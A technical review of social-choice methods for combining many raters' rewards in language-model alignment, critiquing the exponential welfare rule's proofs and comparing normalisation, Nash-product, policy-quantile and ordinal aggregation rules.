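|---|---|---|---|
| One comparison per rater, pooled | Utilities are symmetric around the average | Which response has the higher average reward | Ranking by the plain average |
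| Many comparisons from each rater | Everyone answers equally consistently, and the assumed curve is right | Each rater's reward gaps within a prompt | Weighted sum |
| The same, including a known response for each prompt that serves everyone equally well | As in the row above | Reward gaps and a shared zero point | Weighted sum, exponential function |
| Willingness to pay | Money is worth the same to everyone, and the stated amounts are sincere | Each rater's reward gaps, within and between prompts | Weighted sum |
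| Numerical ratings | Everyone uses the scale alike, and no reward lies beyond its ends | Levels and gaps | Weighted sum, exponential function |

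## The exponential rule proposed for reward models, and where its proofs hold

Park and colleagues made the main proposal for using the exponential function in reward modelling. Their method learns from comparisons, which do not reveal the zero points that the function needs. They posted the paper on 30 April 2024 and revised it on 27 May, and the details below follow the revised version. The method works as described for the plain average, but for the exponential function, several of the proofs need information about levels that comparisons don't contain.

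### From individual reward models to one policy

A developer who fits one reward model to everybody's comparisons has plenty of data but gets a model that may describe no one. Fitting a separate model to each rater avoids this, but most raters supply too few comparisons to train a neural network. Park and colleagues take a middle course. One shared network turns each prompt and response into k numbers, called features, and each rater has a short list of weights that says how much that rater cares about each feature:

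r_i(x, y) = θ_i1 h_1(x, y) + … + θ_ik h_k(x, y).

All raters' comparisons help train the features h_1, …, h_k. With 100 features, each additional rater adds only 100 parameters to a network that may have billions. For populations that fall into a few types, the paper also offers a method that sorts raters into clusters and fits one model to each.

The developer can then give each person their own policy or combine the individual rewards into one. For the second option, the paper's Algorithm 4 starts by fitting the features and weights to the comparisons. It does not rely on the best fit alone, however. It collects a set R of all the reward models that predict the raters' choices about as well as the best one does, and gives each policy π the score

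minimum over r in R of [average of W(r_1, …, r_n) under π − average of W(r_1, …, r_n) under a reference policy].

The algorithm scores each policy using the plausible reward model that makes it look worst compared with the reference, then chooses the policy with the highest score. This pessimism guards against a familiar failure in which the policy moves to responses that nobody compared and that the fitted model overrates.

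Theorem 4.1 is the paper's main guarantee for this algorithm. As the number of comparisons grows, the chosen policy's average collective reward should come arbitrarily close to, or exceed, that of any competing policy whose responses the data cover well. The theorem is meant to hold for every α.

### The axioms as printed

Park and colleagues justify the exponential family with six axioms in an appendix. As printed, the shift axiom allows each rater's rewards to shift by a different amount, and only sums satisfy it. The exponential function satisfies the version that adds the same number to everyone's rewards, which is presumably what the paper intended.

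The axiom printed in the appendix may be a slip of notation, but it is the one that comparison data would justify, so a reader who takes it literally has a good argument for the plain sum.

The transfer principle is also misprinted, and correcting it changes the conclusion. The correct principle excludes positive α, so the six axioms yield only part of the family. The paper presents them as yielding all of it, with α free to take any value.

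The table shows which rules remain possible under each combination of the two axioms when there are three or more raters and the other four axioms (monotonicity, symmetry, continuity and separability) hold.

| Shifts that must not matter | Transfer principle | Rules that remain |
|---|---|---|
| A different constant for each rater | None, or the weak version | Plain sum |
| A different constant for each rater | Strict version | None |
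| The same constant for everyone | None | Exponential function with any α, including the plain sum at α = 0 |
| The same constant for everyone | Weak version | Exponential function with α below 0, and the plain sum |
| The same constant for everyone | Strict version | Exponential function with α below 0 |

A developer can still cite the axioms for a negative α, provided that the common-shift version is the right one for the data.

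### Why more comparisons do not shrink the error

The proof of Theorem 4.1 first considers each rater separately. Comparisons show how much better the rater finds y than y′, so with enough of them the fitted gap r_i(y) − r_i(y′) comes close to the true one. The proof then bounds the error in the collective gap, W at y minus W at y′, by a constant C_α times the errors in the individual gaps.

This step is correct for the plain average. The collective gap is the average of the individual gaps, so its error is at most the average of their errors.

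For the exponential function, the constant can be infinite. Take two raters and α = −1:

| | Rewards for y | Rewards for y′ | W at y | W at y′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Fitted | 1, 5 | 0, 6 | 1.68 | 0.69 |

The fitted model scores both responses 5 points too high for rater 2. Both individual gaps are still exactly right, since rater 1 prefers y by 1 point and rater 2 prefers y′ by 1 point. But the collective gap is 0.98 when it should be 0. The error in the individual gaps is 0, so no finite constant times that error can bound the error in the collective gap. If y′ were actually slightly better for the group, the fitted model would still rank y higher, however many comparisons the raters supplied.

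Pessimism doesn't restore the guarantee either. Subtracting the reference policy's score cancels a constant that all raters share, but not constants that differ between raters. If comparisons are the only evidence and the reward models may have any constants, the set R includes models with every possible combination of constants. In some of these models, rater i's rewards are far below everyone else's. For negative α, W then depends almost entirely on rater i, and the policy's score is rater i's own gain over the reference policy. R contains such models for every rater, so a policy's pessimistic score can never be higher than the smallest gain it gives any rater.

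In the running example, this would stop training. The rewards of raters 2 and 3 add up to 2 for each of the three responses, so any policy that raises one rater's reward above its level under the reference policy lowers the other's by the same amount. No policy can therefore score above 0, the reference policy's score. Limiting the size of the rewards would restrict the constants and weaken the effect, but the developer's choice of limit would determine how far the zero points may differ.

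### Whether a formula without a constant helps

The formula for r_i(x, y) has no constant term, so a developer cannot simply add 5 to rater 3's rewards. The problem may still arise, depending on where the features come from.

When the network learns the features, it can easily bring the constant back. One feature may come out the same for all responses to a prompt, and a rater's weight on it then works as a constant term. The network can also add a fixed number c_m to each feature h_m. Rater i's rewards then all rise by

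θ_i1 c_1 + … + θ_ik c_k,

which differs between raters whose weights differ. No gap between two responses changes, so the comparisons give training no reason to prefer one set of numbers to another.

Fixed features are more restrictive. If every combination of them differs between the compared responses in at least one comparison, the gaps determine each rater's weights, the weights determine the levels, and C_α is finite. C_α may still be very large if some feature hardly varied in the data, because a small error in the gaps then allows a large error in that feature's weight.

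Even in this favourable case, the levels reflect the developer's choice of features. Let the only feature be length, in hundreds of words. Rater 1 gains a point for every extra hundred words and rater 2 loses one. They judge a short answer of 200 words and a long one of 400. The developer may count length from zero, or may code it as the difference from some typical length, as statisticians often do:

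| Length counted from | Rewards for the short answer | Rewards for the long answer | W, short | W, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 words | 2, −2 | 4, −4 | −1.33 | −3.31 |
| 300 words | −1, 1 | 1, −1 | −0.43 | −0.43 |
| 600 words | −4, 4 | −2, 2 | −3.31 | −1.33 |

With α = −1, the short answer wins in the first row, the answers tie in the second, and the long one wins in the third, even though all three codings predict the same choices. The results differ because the formula assumes that an answer whose features are all zero serves both raters equally well, and each row applies this assumption to an answer of a different length. It's hard to see why a person who likes detail and a person who likes brevity should be equally happy with an answer of no words, though that may be a natural zero point. When a network learns the features, nobody chooses the zero point.

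The guarantee can be made sound if each prompt comes with one reference response whose reward is known for every rater, and raters compare other responses with it. Each reward gap to the reference then determines the other response's reward level. The marginal weights in W are positive and add up to 1, so errors in these levels change W by at most the largest error for any single rater. The error in the collective gap between two responses is at most twice that, for any α. However, it is difficult to find a reference response whose reward is known for every rater.

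The problem does not affect the half of the paper that gives each rater a separate policy, because a wrong constant is harmless when there is only one rater.

### Pooling probabilities instead of rewards

Park and colleagues also consider raters who report probabilities. Such a rater might give one answer 70 per cent and another 30 per cent, which says more than a bare choice. The paper interprets these reports with the Plackett-Luce model, an extension of Bradley-Terry to more than two responses:

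P_i(y) = exp(r_i(y)) / Z_i, where Z_i is the sum of exp(r_i) over all the candidate responses.

It then pools the reports with a rule that has the same parameter α:

P(y) ∝ [average of P_i(y)^α]^(1/α).

This is a power mean of the probabilities, which becomes their geometric mean as α approaches 0.

According to Theorem 4.3, if the raters' rewards share a bound, pooling their probabilities gives the same result as combining their rewards with W and turning the combined rewards into probabilities. If so, a developer could collect whichever kind of feedback was easier.

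A case with two raters and two answers shows that the premise is too weak. Rater 1 gives both answers a reward of 0. Rater 2 gives the first answer 0 and the second 5. The lowest reward is 0 for both raters, so they share a lower bound. At α = −1 the results are:

| | First answer | Second answer |
|---|---|---|
| Rater 1's probabilities | 50% | 50% |
| Rater 2's probabilities | 0.7% | 99.3% |
| Pooled probabilities | 1.9% | 98.1% |
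| Combined reward W | 0 | 0.69 |
| Probabilities from W | 33.5% | 66.5% |

If both routes were equivalent, the third and fifth rows would agree.

The error comes from the normalising constants Z_i, which enter when exp(r_i(y)) is replaced with Z_i · P_i(y) to get from probabilities to rewards. The constants drop out of the final probabilities if they are equal for all raters, but a shared bound doesn't make them equal, and here Z_1 is 2 while Z_2 is about 149. At α = 0 they drop out even when they differ, because a geometric mean turns them into one common factor. So the theorem holds for the plain average without any assumption about bounds, but it needs equal constants for other values of α.

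Taking logarithms shows that pooling applies the exponential function to each rater's log-probabilities, r_i(y) − log Z_i, so unequal constants Z_i shift the raters relative to each other. The log-probabilities are −0.69 for both answers for rater 1, and −5.01 and −0.01 for rater 2. Both raters have a reward of 0 for the first answer, but rater 2's log-probability is more than 4 points lower than rater 1's, so a negative α protects rater 2.

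Seen this way, pooling has an advantage that the paper's theorem obscures. Adding a constant to all of a rater's rewards does not change that rater's probabilities, so the pooled result does not depend on the unknown zero points of the raters' rewards. Pooling sets these zero points by the convention that each rater's probabilities add up to 1.

But this convention makes the result depend on which candidates happen to be on the list. Add a third answer that rater 1 rates 5 and rater 2 rates 0. Now Z_1 and Z_2 are both about 150, and pooling agrees with W. The first answer's odds against the second were about 1 to 50 before the addition and are about 1 to 2 after it, although neither rater has changed their mind about either answer. A system that samples a fresh set of candidates for each prompt would weight its raters partly by accident. (Probability reports also give raters an opening to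 exaggerate, and the paper designs payments to discourage that.)

### The experiments

The experiments use short summaries of Reddit posts and two openly available language models, GPT-J 6B and LLaMA 3 8B, with about 6 and 8 billion parameters. To study differences between people, Park and colleagues took 5,373 comparisons from each of five workers, or 26,865 in all. A shared representation should matter most when each rater has given only a few judgements, and these data cannot show how well it works in that case because each worker gave thousands.

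For the aggregation rule, they instead treated three aspects of a summary's quality as the individual rewards, combined them with the exponential function at five values of α, and printed samples of the resulting summaries.

Samples like these can show that the method runs and that α affects the text, but not which α serves people better, and the paper gives no measurements of that. Aspects of quality are also a doubtful substitute for people. A summary that scores badly on one aspect is flawed for everyone who reads it, while an answer that rater 3 dislikes may be excellent for raters 1 and 2. A very low score on one aspect can still be worth avoiding, since a fluent summary that gets the story wrong is useless. But that is unrelated to the usual moral reason for a negative α, which is the claims of a badly served person.

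A more direct test would be to train policies at several values of α, ask new people from each group to judge the results, and check whether the worst-served group fares better as α becomes more negative. A second would be to refit the individual reward models with different constants for different raters, which the comparisons allow, and see whether the policy changes. The published experiments include neither test, but the calculations above suggest that refitting could change the policy a great deal.

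### What later work has taken up

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) cites the proposal among several methods that make the aggregation rule more explicit, and describes some of the connections as "preprint-level rather than settled practice". Follow-ups in 2025 and 2026 have developed parts of the proposal or taken other approaches.

*A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF*, a 2025 conference paper by Liu, is a fairly direct successor to the personalised half. It drops the assumption that everybody's rewards are weightings of one common set of features, which it calls restrictive. The method uses low-rank adaptation, which adjusts a large network by adding a small number of trainable parameters, to capture both what raters share and how they differ. The paper gives its own guarantees about how much data is enough and reports supporting results on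 real datasets.

A developer with several reward models does not have to merge them. The 2026 survey by Halpern and colleagues describes systems that train one model for each segment of the population and then sample from the mixture, so that different answers reflect different users' preferences. Over repeated use, this preserves the population's variety and counteracts the tendency of trained models to repeat a few high-reward responses. However, any single answer may suit only one group, which an inequality-averse rule applied to each response is meant to prevent.

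*Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* (2025) shares the concern for low rewards but uses a different formula. It objects to linear sums because many slightly positive rewards can outweigh one that is critically low. It gives each reward a threshold τ_i, the lowest level at which an answer is satisfactory, and transforms the rewards before adding them up, so that a shortfall below the threshold counts heavily and a further gain above it counts for little. The rewards measure qualities such as freedom from political bias, so this is again a rule for combining aspects of an answer. Still, the thresholds make each scale's reference point explicit, so people can dispute where it is set.

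*Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* (2025) uses the power family of welfare functions, which requires positive rewards. It recommends applying the welfare function to the actual totals from a single run when that run is what matters, and to expected totals when the same policy will run many times.

The weighted sum remains the choice in more recent theoretical work, including *The Sign Estimator*. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, from August 2026, adds up individual welfares with fixed weights. It defines the welfare of rater i through pairs of responses that a deployed model has to choose between:

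U_i = average over pairs of [rater i's gap between the two responses] · [probability that the model picks the first − ½].

The paper then collects everything about a model that affects welfare into one list of numbers, called the impact vector. Each person's welfare is a linear function of this vector, and so is any weighted sum of people's welfare. Finding the best model then means maximising a linear function over a convex set, which is one of the easiest kinds of optimisation problem.

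This convenience is a weaker argument against the exponential function than it may seem. With a negative α, the exponential function of the U_i is concave in the impact vector, and maximising a concave function over a convex set is also a well-understood problem. The definition also provides the zero point that Park and colleagues' proof lacks, because a model that picks between responses at random gives every rater a welfare of exactly 0. But using that zero to decide who is worst off would assume that random choices leave everyone equally well off. The raters' units would also remain as uncertain as before, since each U_i grows in proportion to the gaps on rater i's own scale.

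## Rescaling ratings, and rules that need no common scale

If the data don't determine each rater's units and zero point, a developer can either rescale each rater's rewards before combining them or choose a rule whose result doesn't depend on those units and zero points. Rescaling requires assuming that certain responses are equally good for everyone. The table lists four ways to rescale.

| Rescaling | New rating of response y | What it treats as equal for all raters | What it fixes |
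|---|---|---|---|
| Range | (r_i(y) − min_i) / (max_i − min_i) | Each rater's worst response, and each rater's best | Unit and zero point |
| Standardising | (r_i(y) − mean_i) / sd_i | Each rater's average, and one standard deviation (sd) from it | Unit and zero point |
| Gain over a reference | r_i(y) − r_i(y_ref) | One reference response | Zero point |
| Two anchors | (r_i(y) − r_i(y_low)) / (r_i(y_high) − r_i(y_low)) | Two shared benchmark responses | Unit and zero point |

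The weighted sum requires comparable units across raters but no common zero point. Subtracting a reference from each rater's ratings therefore doesn't help, while the other three methods do, because they make the units comparable. The exponential function requires both comparable units and a common zero point, so subtracting a reference is enough only if the raters' units already agree.

### Giving every rater the same range

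Economists call the sum of range-normalised ratings relative utilitarianism. In the running example, it ranks the responses in the same order as the plain average. We now add a response D, which raters 1 and 2 rate −5 and rater 3 rates −2.

| Response | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 | Sum | Sum after adding D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| B | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.33 |
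| C | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1.50 | 2.28 |

No rater prefers D to any other response, but adding it reverses the whole ranking. D widens the ranges of raters 1 and 2 from 3 points to 9, so each of their points counts a third as much as before, while rater 3's range stays the same. The ranking also reverses if A and B are the only other responses, with A beating B by 2 to 1 until D is added. *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024) notes that Kenneth Arrow pointed out this sensitivity to dominated alternatives in 1951.

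Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, accept the sensitivity and derive the rule from axioms. They want a collective ranking that obeys expected utility theory, respects unanimity and treats people alike. No rule can do this for all preferences if it must also ignore preferences about outcomes outside the menu (independence) and keep its ranking of the remaining outcomes when other outcomes are removed (menu independence). They therefore relax one of these conditions at a time. Their weaker version of menu independence requires the ranking to stay the same only if each person is indifferent between the removed outcome and some lottery over the remaining ones. This means that each person's reward for the removed outcome lies within the range of their rewards for the remaining outcomes. Response C meets this condition relative to A and B, but D does not.

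Relaxing menu independence leads to a sum of ratings rescaled by each person's range over the available outcomes, while relaxing independence leads to ranges set by all possible outcomes. The economists Dhillon and Mertens had already characterised the second rule in 1999. Peitler and Schlag mention that the 1999 theorem does not cover people with identical or opposite preferences. This excludes the running example, where raters 2 and 3 have opposite preferences because their rewards always add up to 2.

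The two versions can favor opposite outcomes. Peitler and Schlag retell an example by David Pearce about five children. Under outcome x, four of them get 1,001 toys each and the fifth dies of a curable illness. Under y, the four get 1,000 toys each and the fifth recovers. If only x and y set the ranges, x wins by 4 to 1, because one extra toy moves a child's rating from the bottom of the scale to the top. If the ranges also cover outcomes in which one of the other children dies, the extra toy adds almost nothing to the rating and y wins.

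A developer faces the same choice about which responses to use when setting each rater's range. If the range comes from a few sampled responses, rescaling stretches small differences across the full scale, and with only two responses the method is a majority vote. A range taken over everything the model might write depends on the most extreme responses, which the reward model predicts worst because they are rare in the data.

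### Are equal ranges a fact or a decision?

It is hard to believe that everyone cares equally about the difference between their best and worst answers. The tone of an answer may insult one reader while another barely notices it, yet range normalisation gives both readers the same distance between best and worst. *Rational Bargaining* (2026) describes two agents who bargain over an item worth $100 to one and $50 to the other. If these figures can be compared between agents, the first agent should get the item, but range normalisation turns both values into 1, so the agents tie.

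The better defence is that equal ranges give people an equal say, as equal numbers of votes do. *Quantifying Inefficiency* reports that Edi Karni based the method on an axiom of impartiality. Other conventions serve the same purpose. *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities* (Aziz, 2019) reports that researchers in computational social choice commonly assume that each person's utilities add up to 1. Someone who wants a single item then gives it a utility of 1, while someone who likes four items equally gives each 0.25. These conventions define an equal say differently, and no observation of the raters would show which definition is right.

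The result also depends on whether ratings are rescaled separately for each prompt or across all prompts. Suppose that 90 well-off college applicants would find an answer slightly more convenient if it left out the Pell Grant, and 10 low-income applicants need to hear about it. If ratings are rescaled separately for each prompt, everyone's preference counts equally and leaving the grant out wins by 90 to 10. Rescaling across prompts instead sets each person's largest gap between answers on any prompt to 1. If the gap on this prompt is then 0.05 for each well-off applicant and 0.8 for each low-income one, mentioning the grant wins by 8 to 4.5. This method gives people more influence on the prompts that matter more to them, but it still assumes that everyone has equally much at stake on their most important prompt. It also requires each rater to be equally consistent on all prompts, since otherwise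 the fitted gaps on different prompts are in different units.

Equal ranges cause a deeper problem for the exponential function, because they hide which people are badly off, and those are the people the function is supposed to protect. Even if every available answer is nearly useless to someone, their best answer gets a 1, like everyone else's. Response B served everybody equally on the original scale, but on the normalised scale it is the worst possible answer for two raters and comes last at every negative α. A comes first until α falls to about −1.5, and C comes first below that.

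### Averages, references and anchors

Standardising uses all of a rater's ratings, so a single extreme rating has less influence. It still violates independence. In the running example, the sum of standardised ratings ranks the responses A, C, B, and adding D changes their order to B, C, A. Unlike range normalisation, standardising also depends on how often each response occurs in the data. If the sample contains ten copies each of A, B and C and one copy of D, A comes first again. Each rater's average becomes zero, so a group that the model serves badly overall appears to do as well as any other.

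Measuring gains over a reference response is useful in practice because we can infer the gains from comparisons, as long as the raters' units agree. The table shows the exponential function at α = −1 for different choices of zero point.

| Zero point for each rater | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| As recorded | −0.91 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Response A | 0.00 | −2.60 | −1.39 |
| Response B | −1.91 | 0.00 | −0.10 |
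| Response C | −0.95 | −0.93 | 0.00 |
| Average of the three | −0.64 | −1.05 | −0.04 |

Each response wins when it is the reference. For negative α, the collective reward of a set of gains and losses is never higher than their average, so a change that helps some raters and hurts others must raise the average considerably to beat the reference. A averages 0.5 points more than C, which is not enough when C is the reference. The method therefore favours the status quo, even if the reference neglects rater 3. All raters count as equally well off under the reference, so repairing that neglect counts as putting rater 3 ahead of the others.

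The last row uses each rater's expected reward under a reference policy that gives the three responses equal probabilities. Park and colleagues subtract a reference policy's score only after combining the raters. Subtracting each rater's expected reward before combining the raters would remove their separate constants and give a collective reward that comparisons can determine. But the developer would then have to accept that the reference policy serves everyone equally well.

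Two anchors fix the unit as well. A project could ask every rater to judge the same two benchmark answers, for instance a string of random characters and a carefully checked answer. Adding responses later does not move the anchors, so the ranking of two responses depends only on their own ratings and those of the anchors. This violates independence much less than the first two methods do. Suitable anchors are hard to find, though. Random characters are useless to everyone, but getting a useless answer is worse for someone asking about chest pain than for someone asking for a joke. An anchor for the high end of the scale is even harder to find, because people who disagree about answers in general will probably disagree about the benchmark too.

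### Normalisation as a choice of unit

Caradonna and Raines, whose theory of comparable utility uses operations that raise everyone's utility by the same amount, show that several well-known rules differ only in the operation they use as a unit. Applied to a policy, one such operation moves a percentage point of probability from one response to another that every rater prefers. If a developer declares this move to be worth the same to everyone, each rater's weight in the sum must be

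w_i = 1 / (r_i(y_high) − r_i(y_low)),

which gives the same ranking as the two-anchor method. If all people agree on which outcome is best and which is worst, moving probability from the worst to the best yields relative utilitarianism. Other moves that everybody welcomes yield other weighted sums of the kind in Harsanyi's theorem. The weights that Harsanyi left open therefore amount to an open choice of unit.

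In the running example with D included, all three raters prefer both B and C to D, and the theory allows either the move from D to B or the move from D to C as the unit. Using the move from D to B gives the raters weights of 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3, which puts C first and ties A and B. Using the move from D to C gives weights of 1/7.5, 1/7 and 1/2, and the order becomes B, C, A.

Without D, no common unit exists. Caradonna and Raines prove a criterion for whether raters share a unit. Applied to expected rewards, the test is whether some set of weights, possibly negative, adds up to 1 and makes the weighted total of the raters' rewards the same for every response. If so, the rewards are not comparable. Weights of ½ on rater 2 and ½ on rater 3 give a total of 1 for A, B and C alike. Any policy change that raises one of these raters' rewards lowers the other's, so no operation can raise both by the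 same positive amount. The test also rejects two raters who have the same preferences in different units. If r_2 is always twice r_1, weights of 2 on r_1 and −1 on r_2 give a total of 0 for every response, and one of the scales needs correcting. Range normalisation produces a ranking even when the rewards fail the test, so obtaining a ranking this way does not show that the raters share a unit.

Another kind of operation changes the share of the worst outcome in a lottery. If it multiplies the distance between each person's expected utility and their utility for the worst outcome by exp(t), the logarithm of that distance rises by t for everyone. These logarithms therefore have a common unit, and maximising their sum is equivalent to maximising the Nash product. Caradonna and Raines prove that, for a sufficiently varied population with expected-utility preferences, every common unit comes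 from one of these two kinds of operation or a combination of them. The exponential welfare function adds up terms that are not among the resulting utilities.

The theory also helps interpret normalised ratings. Caradonna and Raines claim only that a planner can treat comparable utilities as amounts of the same thing without contradiction, not that these utilities measure what people feel. Even utilities expressed in money can fail this standard. In their example of three households, such utilities have no common unit despite using the same reference prices, and adding them up favours a different tax reform than adding up comparable utilities does.

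### The Nash product and multi-party training

The Nash product, which multiplies the raters' gains over a fallback outcome, needs no common unit. With D as the fallback in the running example, the gains are (9, 9, 0) for A, (6, 6, 3) for B and (7.5, 7, 2) for C. The products are 0, 108 and 105, so B wins. Rater 3 gains nothing from A, which rules A out however much the others like it.

This rule uses the ratios between one rater's gains and ignores their absolute size, so doubling a gain from 0.1 to 0.2 counts as much as doubling one from 10 to 20. It also violates the shift axiom, because its result depends on where zero is set.

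Zhong and colleagues made the Nash product the main objective of a training method for several parties, each of which may be an individual or a group. Their dataset records which party made each comparison. They describe each prompt and response with a list of d numbers, φ(x, y), and give party m the reward

r_m(x, y) = θ_m · φ(x, y) + C_0,

where θ_m lists how much the party cares about each number. The method assumes that these lists vary along only k shared directions, with k much smaller than d, so the comparisons from all parties help to find the directions. It then builds a confidence set around each party's estimated weights. Each policy's score is the geometric mean of the parties' expected rewards under the least favourable weights in those sets, and the method picks the policy with the highest score.

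With n comparisons from each of M parties, the chosen policy's Nash welfare falls short of the best possible by at most a constant times

C* · √[(k² + d k² log d / M + log(M/δ)) / n],

with probability 1 − δ. C* measures how well the comparisons cover the responses that the best policy would give. Quadrupling the number of comparisons per party halves the bound. The term with d shrinks as the number of parties grows, because the parties share the work of finding the directions. The same bound holds for the plain average and the minimum, so the statistical difficulty gives no reason to prefer one of these three rules. Zhong and colleagues also prove that their policy is approximately Pareto efficient, meaning that another policy could raise one party's expected reward by only a small percentage unless it lowered someone else's. The policy satisfies the transfer principle approximately as well.

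In a simulation with 24 parties in three clusters, the method came closer to the best policy than fitting each party separately did. Pooling all comparisons left a large gap even with thousands of comparisons per party, because a single reward could not represent the clusters' different preferences.

All these guarantees are for deterministic policies, which always give the same response to the same prompt, whereas language models normally sample their responses. The guarantees also assume a fixed constant C_0, which keeps every reward positive, although Zhong and colleagues remark that different values may lead to different policies. Adding the same constant to everybody's ratings also makes the product's ranking depend on the units each rater uses, which it otherwise wouldn't. With C_0 = 20, the products in the running example are 10,368 for A, 9,900 for C and 9,261 for B. If rater 3's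 ratings are five times as large, B gets 11,025, C still gets 9,900 and A gets 5,760, so the order reverses. As C_0 increases, log(C_0 + r) gets closer to a straight line over the range of the ratings, and the ranking gets closer to that of the plain sum.

A developer can make the result independent of each party's units again by subtracting that party's reward for a real fallback instead of adding a constant. A polite refusal might serve as the fallback if every party prefers the policies under consideration to it. This condition may fail for sensitive prompts, where some people would rather see a refusal than an answer they find offensive.

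### Scoring a policy by the alternatives it beats

Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024), in *Policy Aggregation*, avoid both units and zero points. They study automated systems that make repeated decisions, and start from the fact that a person's best policy stays the same when their rewards change unit or zero point. Observing someone's behaviour therefore cannot reveal either. Their score for rater i is

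F_i(π) = the share of all possible policies that rater i likes less than π.

For one prompt with three responses, the possible policies form a triangle whose corners are "always A", "always B" and "always C", and the shares are areas within it. The running example gives these scores:

| Policy | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| A, B and C equally often | 50% | 54% | 46% |
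| A 13%, C 87% | 62.5% | 50% | 50% |

Adding 5 to rater 3's rewards or multiplying them by 5 leaves the table unchanged. A version of the Borda count adds up the scores in the table and selects "always A", because raters 2 and 3 have opposite preferences that cancel out, so rater 1 decides. The max-quantile rule maximises the lowest score and selects the last policy in the table. No policy can give both rater 2 and rater 3 a score above 50 per cent.

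Alamdari and colleagues prove that some policy always gives every rater a score of at least 1/e, or about 37 per cent, however many raters there are. The policy at the centre of gravity of the set of policies achieves this. Branko Grünbaum proved that any straight cut through the centre of gravity of such a set leaves at least this share of its volume on each side, and one side contains the policies a rater likes no better than the central one. No higher bound holds in general. If each rater cares only about their own favourite response and there are as many raters as responses, someone's favourite gets at most an equal share of the probability.

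The experiments simulate inspectors who monitor five warehouses. People care about different warehouses, and their penalties for an incident have randomly chosen scales. When each of five people cared about one warehouse, the max-quantile rule produced a Gini index of 0.02, where 0 means equality. The index was 0.44 for maximising the sum of the raw rewards and 0.29 for maximising the lowest raw reward, with ties broken by the next lowest. However, Alamdari and colleagues calculated the index from range-normalised rewards, so the assumption that equal ranges are fair is built into their measure of success. If the random scales represented real differences in how much an incident would hurt people, ignoring them would be a mistake. The experiments also did not include relative utilitarianism, so they do not show whether the new scores improve on simple range normalisation.

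The two methods are similar. In the triangle, C's scores are 50, 33 and 67 per cent, the same as its range-normalised ratings. Because the policies include lotteries, the scores preserve the relative sizes of the gaps between a rater's rewards and discard only how much that rater has at stake compared with other people. Instead, a policy that beats half the alternatives counts as equally good for every rater.

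The idea would be difficult to apply to a language model because almost all probability distributions over strings of text produce gibberish, so any fluent policy would score close to 100 per cent with every rater. A developer would have to restrict the alternatives, for example to mixtures of a few trained models, and adding another model could then change the scores and the decision. Alamdari and colleagues give an efficient method for the max-quantile rule if the shares are available, but they also prove that finding the policy that most people place in their top few per cent is NP-hard, so an efficient method for that is unlikely to exist.

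### Ranking rules as a fallback

A rule that uses only each rater's order of preference also discards the gaps within one rater's ratings. It treats C the same whether rater 1 considers it nearly as good as A or nearly as bad as B. Such a rule is still a reasonable fallback if a developer trusts the raters' rankings but not their numbers. The usual candidates are the Borda count and Copeland's rule, and both have weaknesses. Halpern and colleagues warn that the Borda count is sensitive to near-duplicates, and language models produce many of these. Adding ten paraphrases of one answer can change how other answers rank. Range normalisation hardly has this weakness, since a paraphrase barely extends any rater's range.

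Unlike an ordinary election, a reward model must rank responses with a formula that also applies to new responses, which limits the rankings it can produce. Suppose the reward is linear in a single feature, such as length, and three responses have feature values of 0, 1 and 2. The reward either rises or falls with the feature, so only two of the six rankings are possible, and the middle response can never come first, whatever the raters prefer.

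Ge and colleagues studied two ordinal axioms in this setting. Pareto optimality requires the reward to follow every unanimous preference. Pairwise majority consistency requires it to agree with the majority on every pair of responses whenever a linear reward can do so. They proved that Bradley-Terry training and every other method that minimises a convex loss of the usual kind violate both axioms. Replacing individual choices with majority votes before training satisfies pairwise majority consistency but not Pareto optimality. They also designed a rule that satisfies both. It fills the ranking from the top in the order of Copeland's rule, skipping any response that no linear reward could place next without overriding a unanimous preference. The rule relies on the assumption that each rater's own ranking comes from a linear reward.

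Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, report a result by Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) that training still violates both Pareto optimality and majority consistency even when the reward is a polynomial of limited degree. Collecting comparisons evenly in all directions of the feature space restores Pareto optimality but not majority consistency.

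Nasipuri and colleagues make no assumption about the raters and measure how far a linear reward is from satisfying the axioms. They add a separate correction ε_y to each response's reward and find the smallest total correction that makes the reward follow all unanimous and majority preferences. If the majority preferences form a cycle, the method drops some of those preferences. When the required margin between rewards is small enough, a total of 0 means that a linear reward satisfies the axioms without correction. The corrections exist only for responses that people have judged, so a deployed model has to rely on the linear part. A second version therefore also penalises the preferences that the linear part gets wrong. On a dataset with separate labels from each annotator, its linear reward violated about 16 per cent fewer of these preferences than Bradley-Terry training did.

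Training with a KL penalty depends on the gaps between rewards as well as their order, so even a perfect ranking is not enough. The gaps between Borda scores reflect how many raters prefer one response to another, not how strongly they prefer it.

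## Exaggerated ratings, estimation errors and results from trained models

Rescaling and ranking rules both use the raters' answers as given. But a rater who knows how a developer will combine the answers may exaggerate, and a reward model estimates each rater's rewards with some error. Both problems affect the exponential function more than the plain average, because a single low number can outweigh many high ones in the exponential function.

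### Complaints have more force than praise

Conitzer and colleagues imagine raters who score a response from 0 to 10. Two give it a 6, and the third thinks it deserves a 3. If the third rater reports 0 to offset the others, the average falls from 5 to 4, closer to the 3 this rater considers right. The median, or middle rating, stays at 6. The exponential function with α = −1 falls from 4.00 to 1.09, almost three times as far as the average.

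Exaggerated praise, by contrast, raises the average more than the exponential value. If one of the satisfied raters reports 10 instead of 6, the average rises by 1.33 and the exponential value by 0.05.

To see why, let p_i be rater i's marginal weight. If this rater's report changes by t points, W changes by

(1/α) · log(1 − p_i + p_i exp(αt)).

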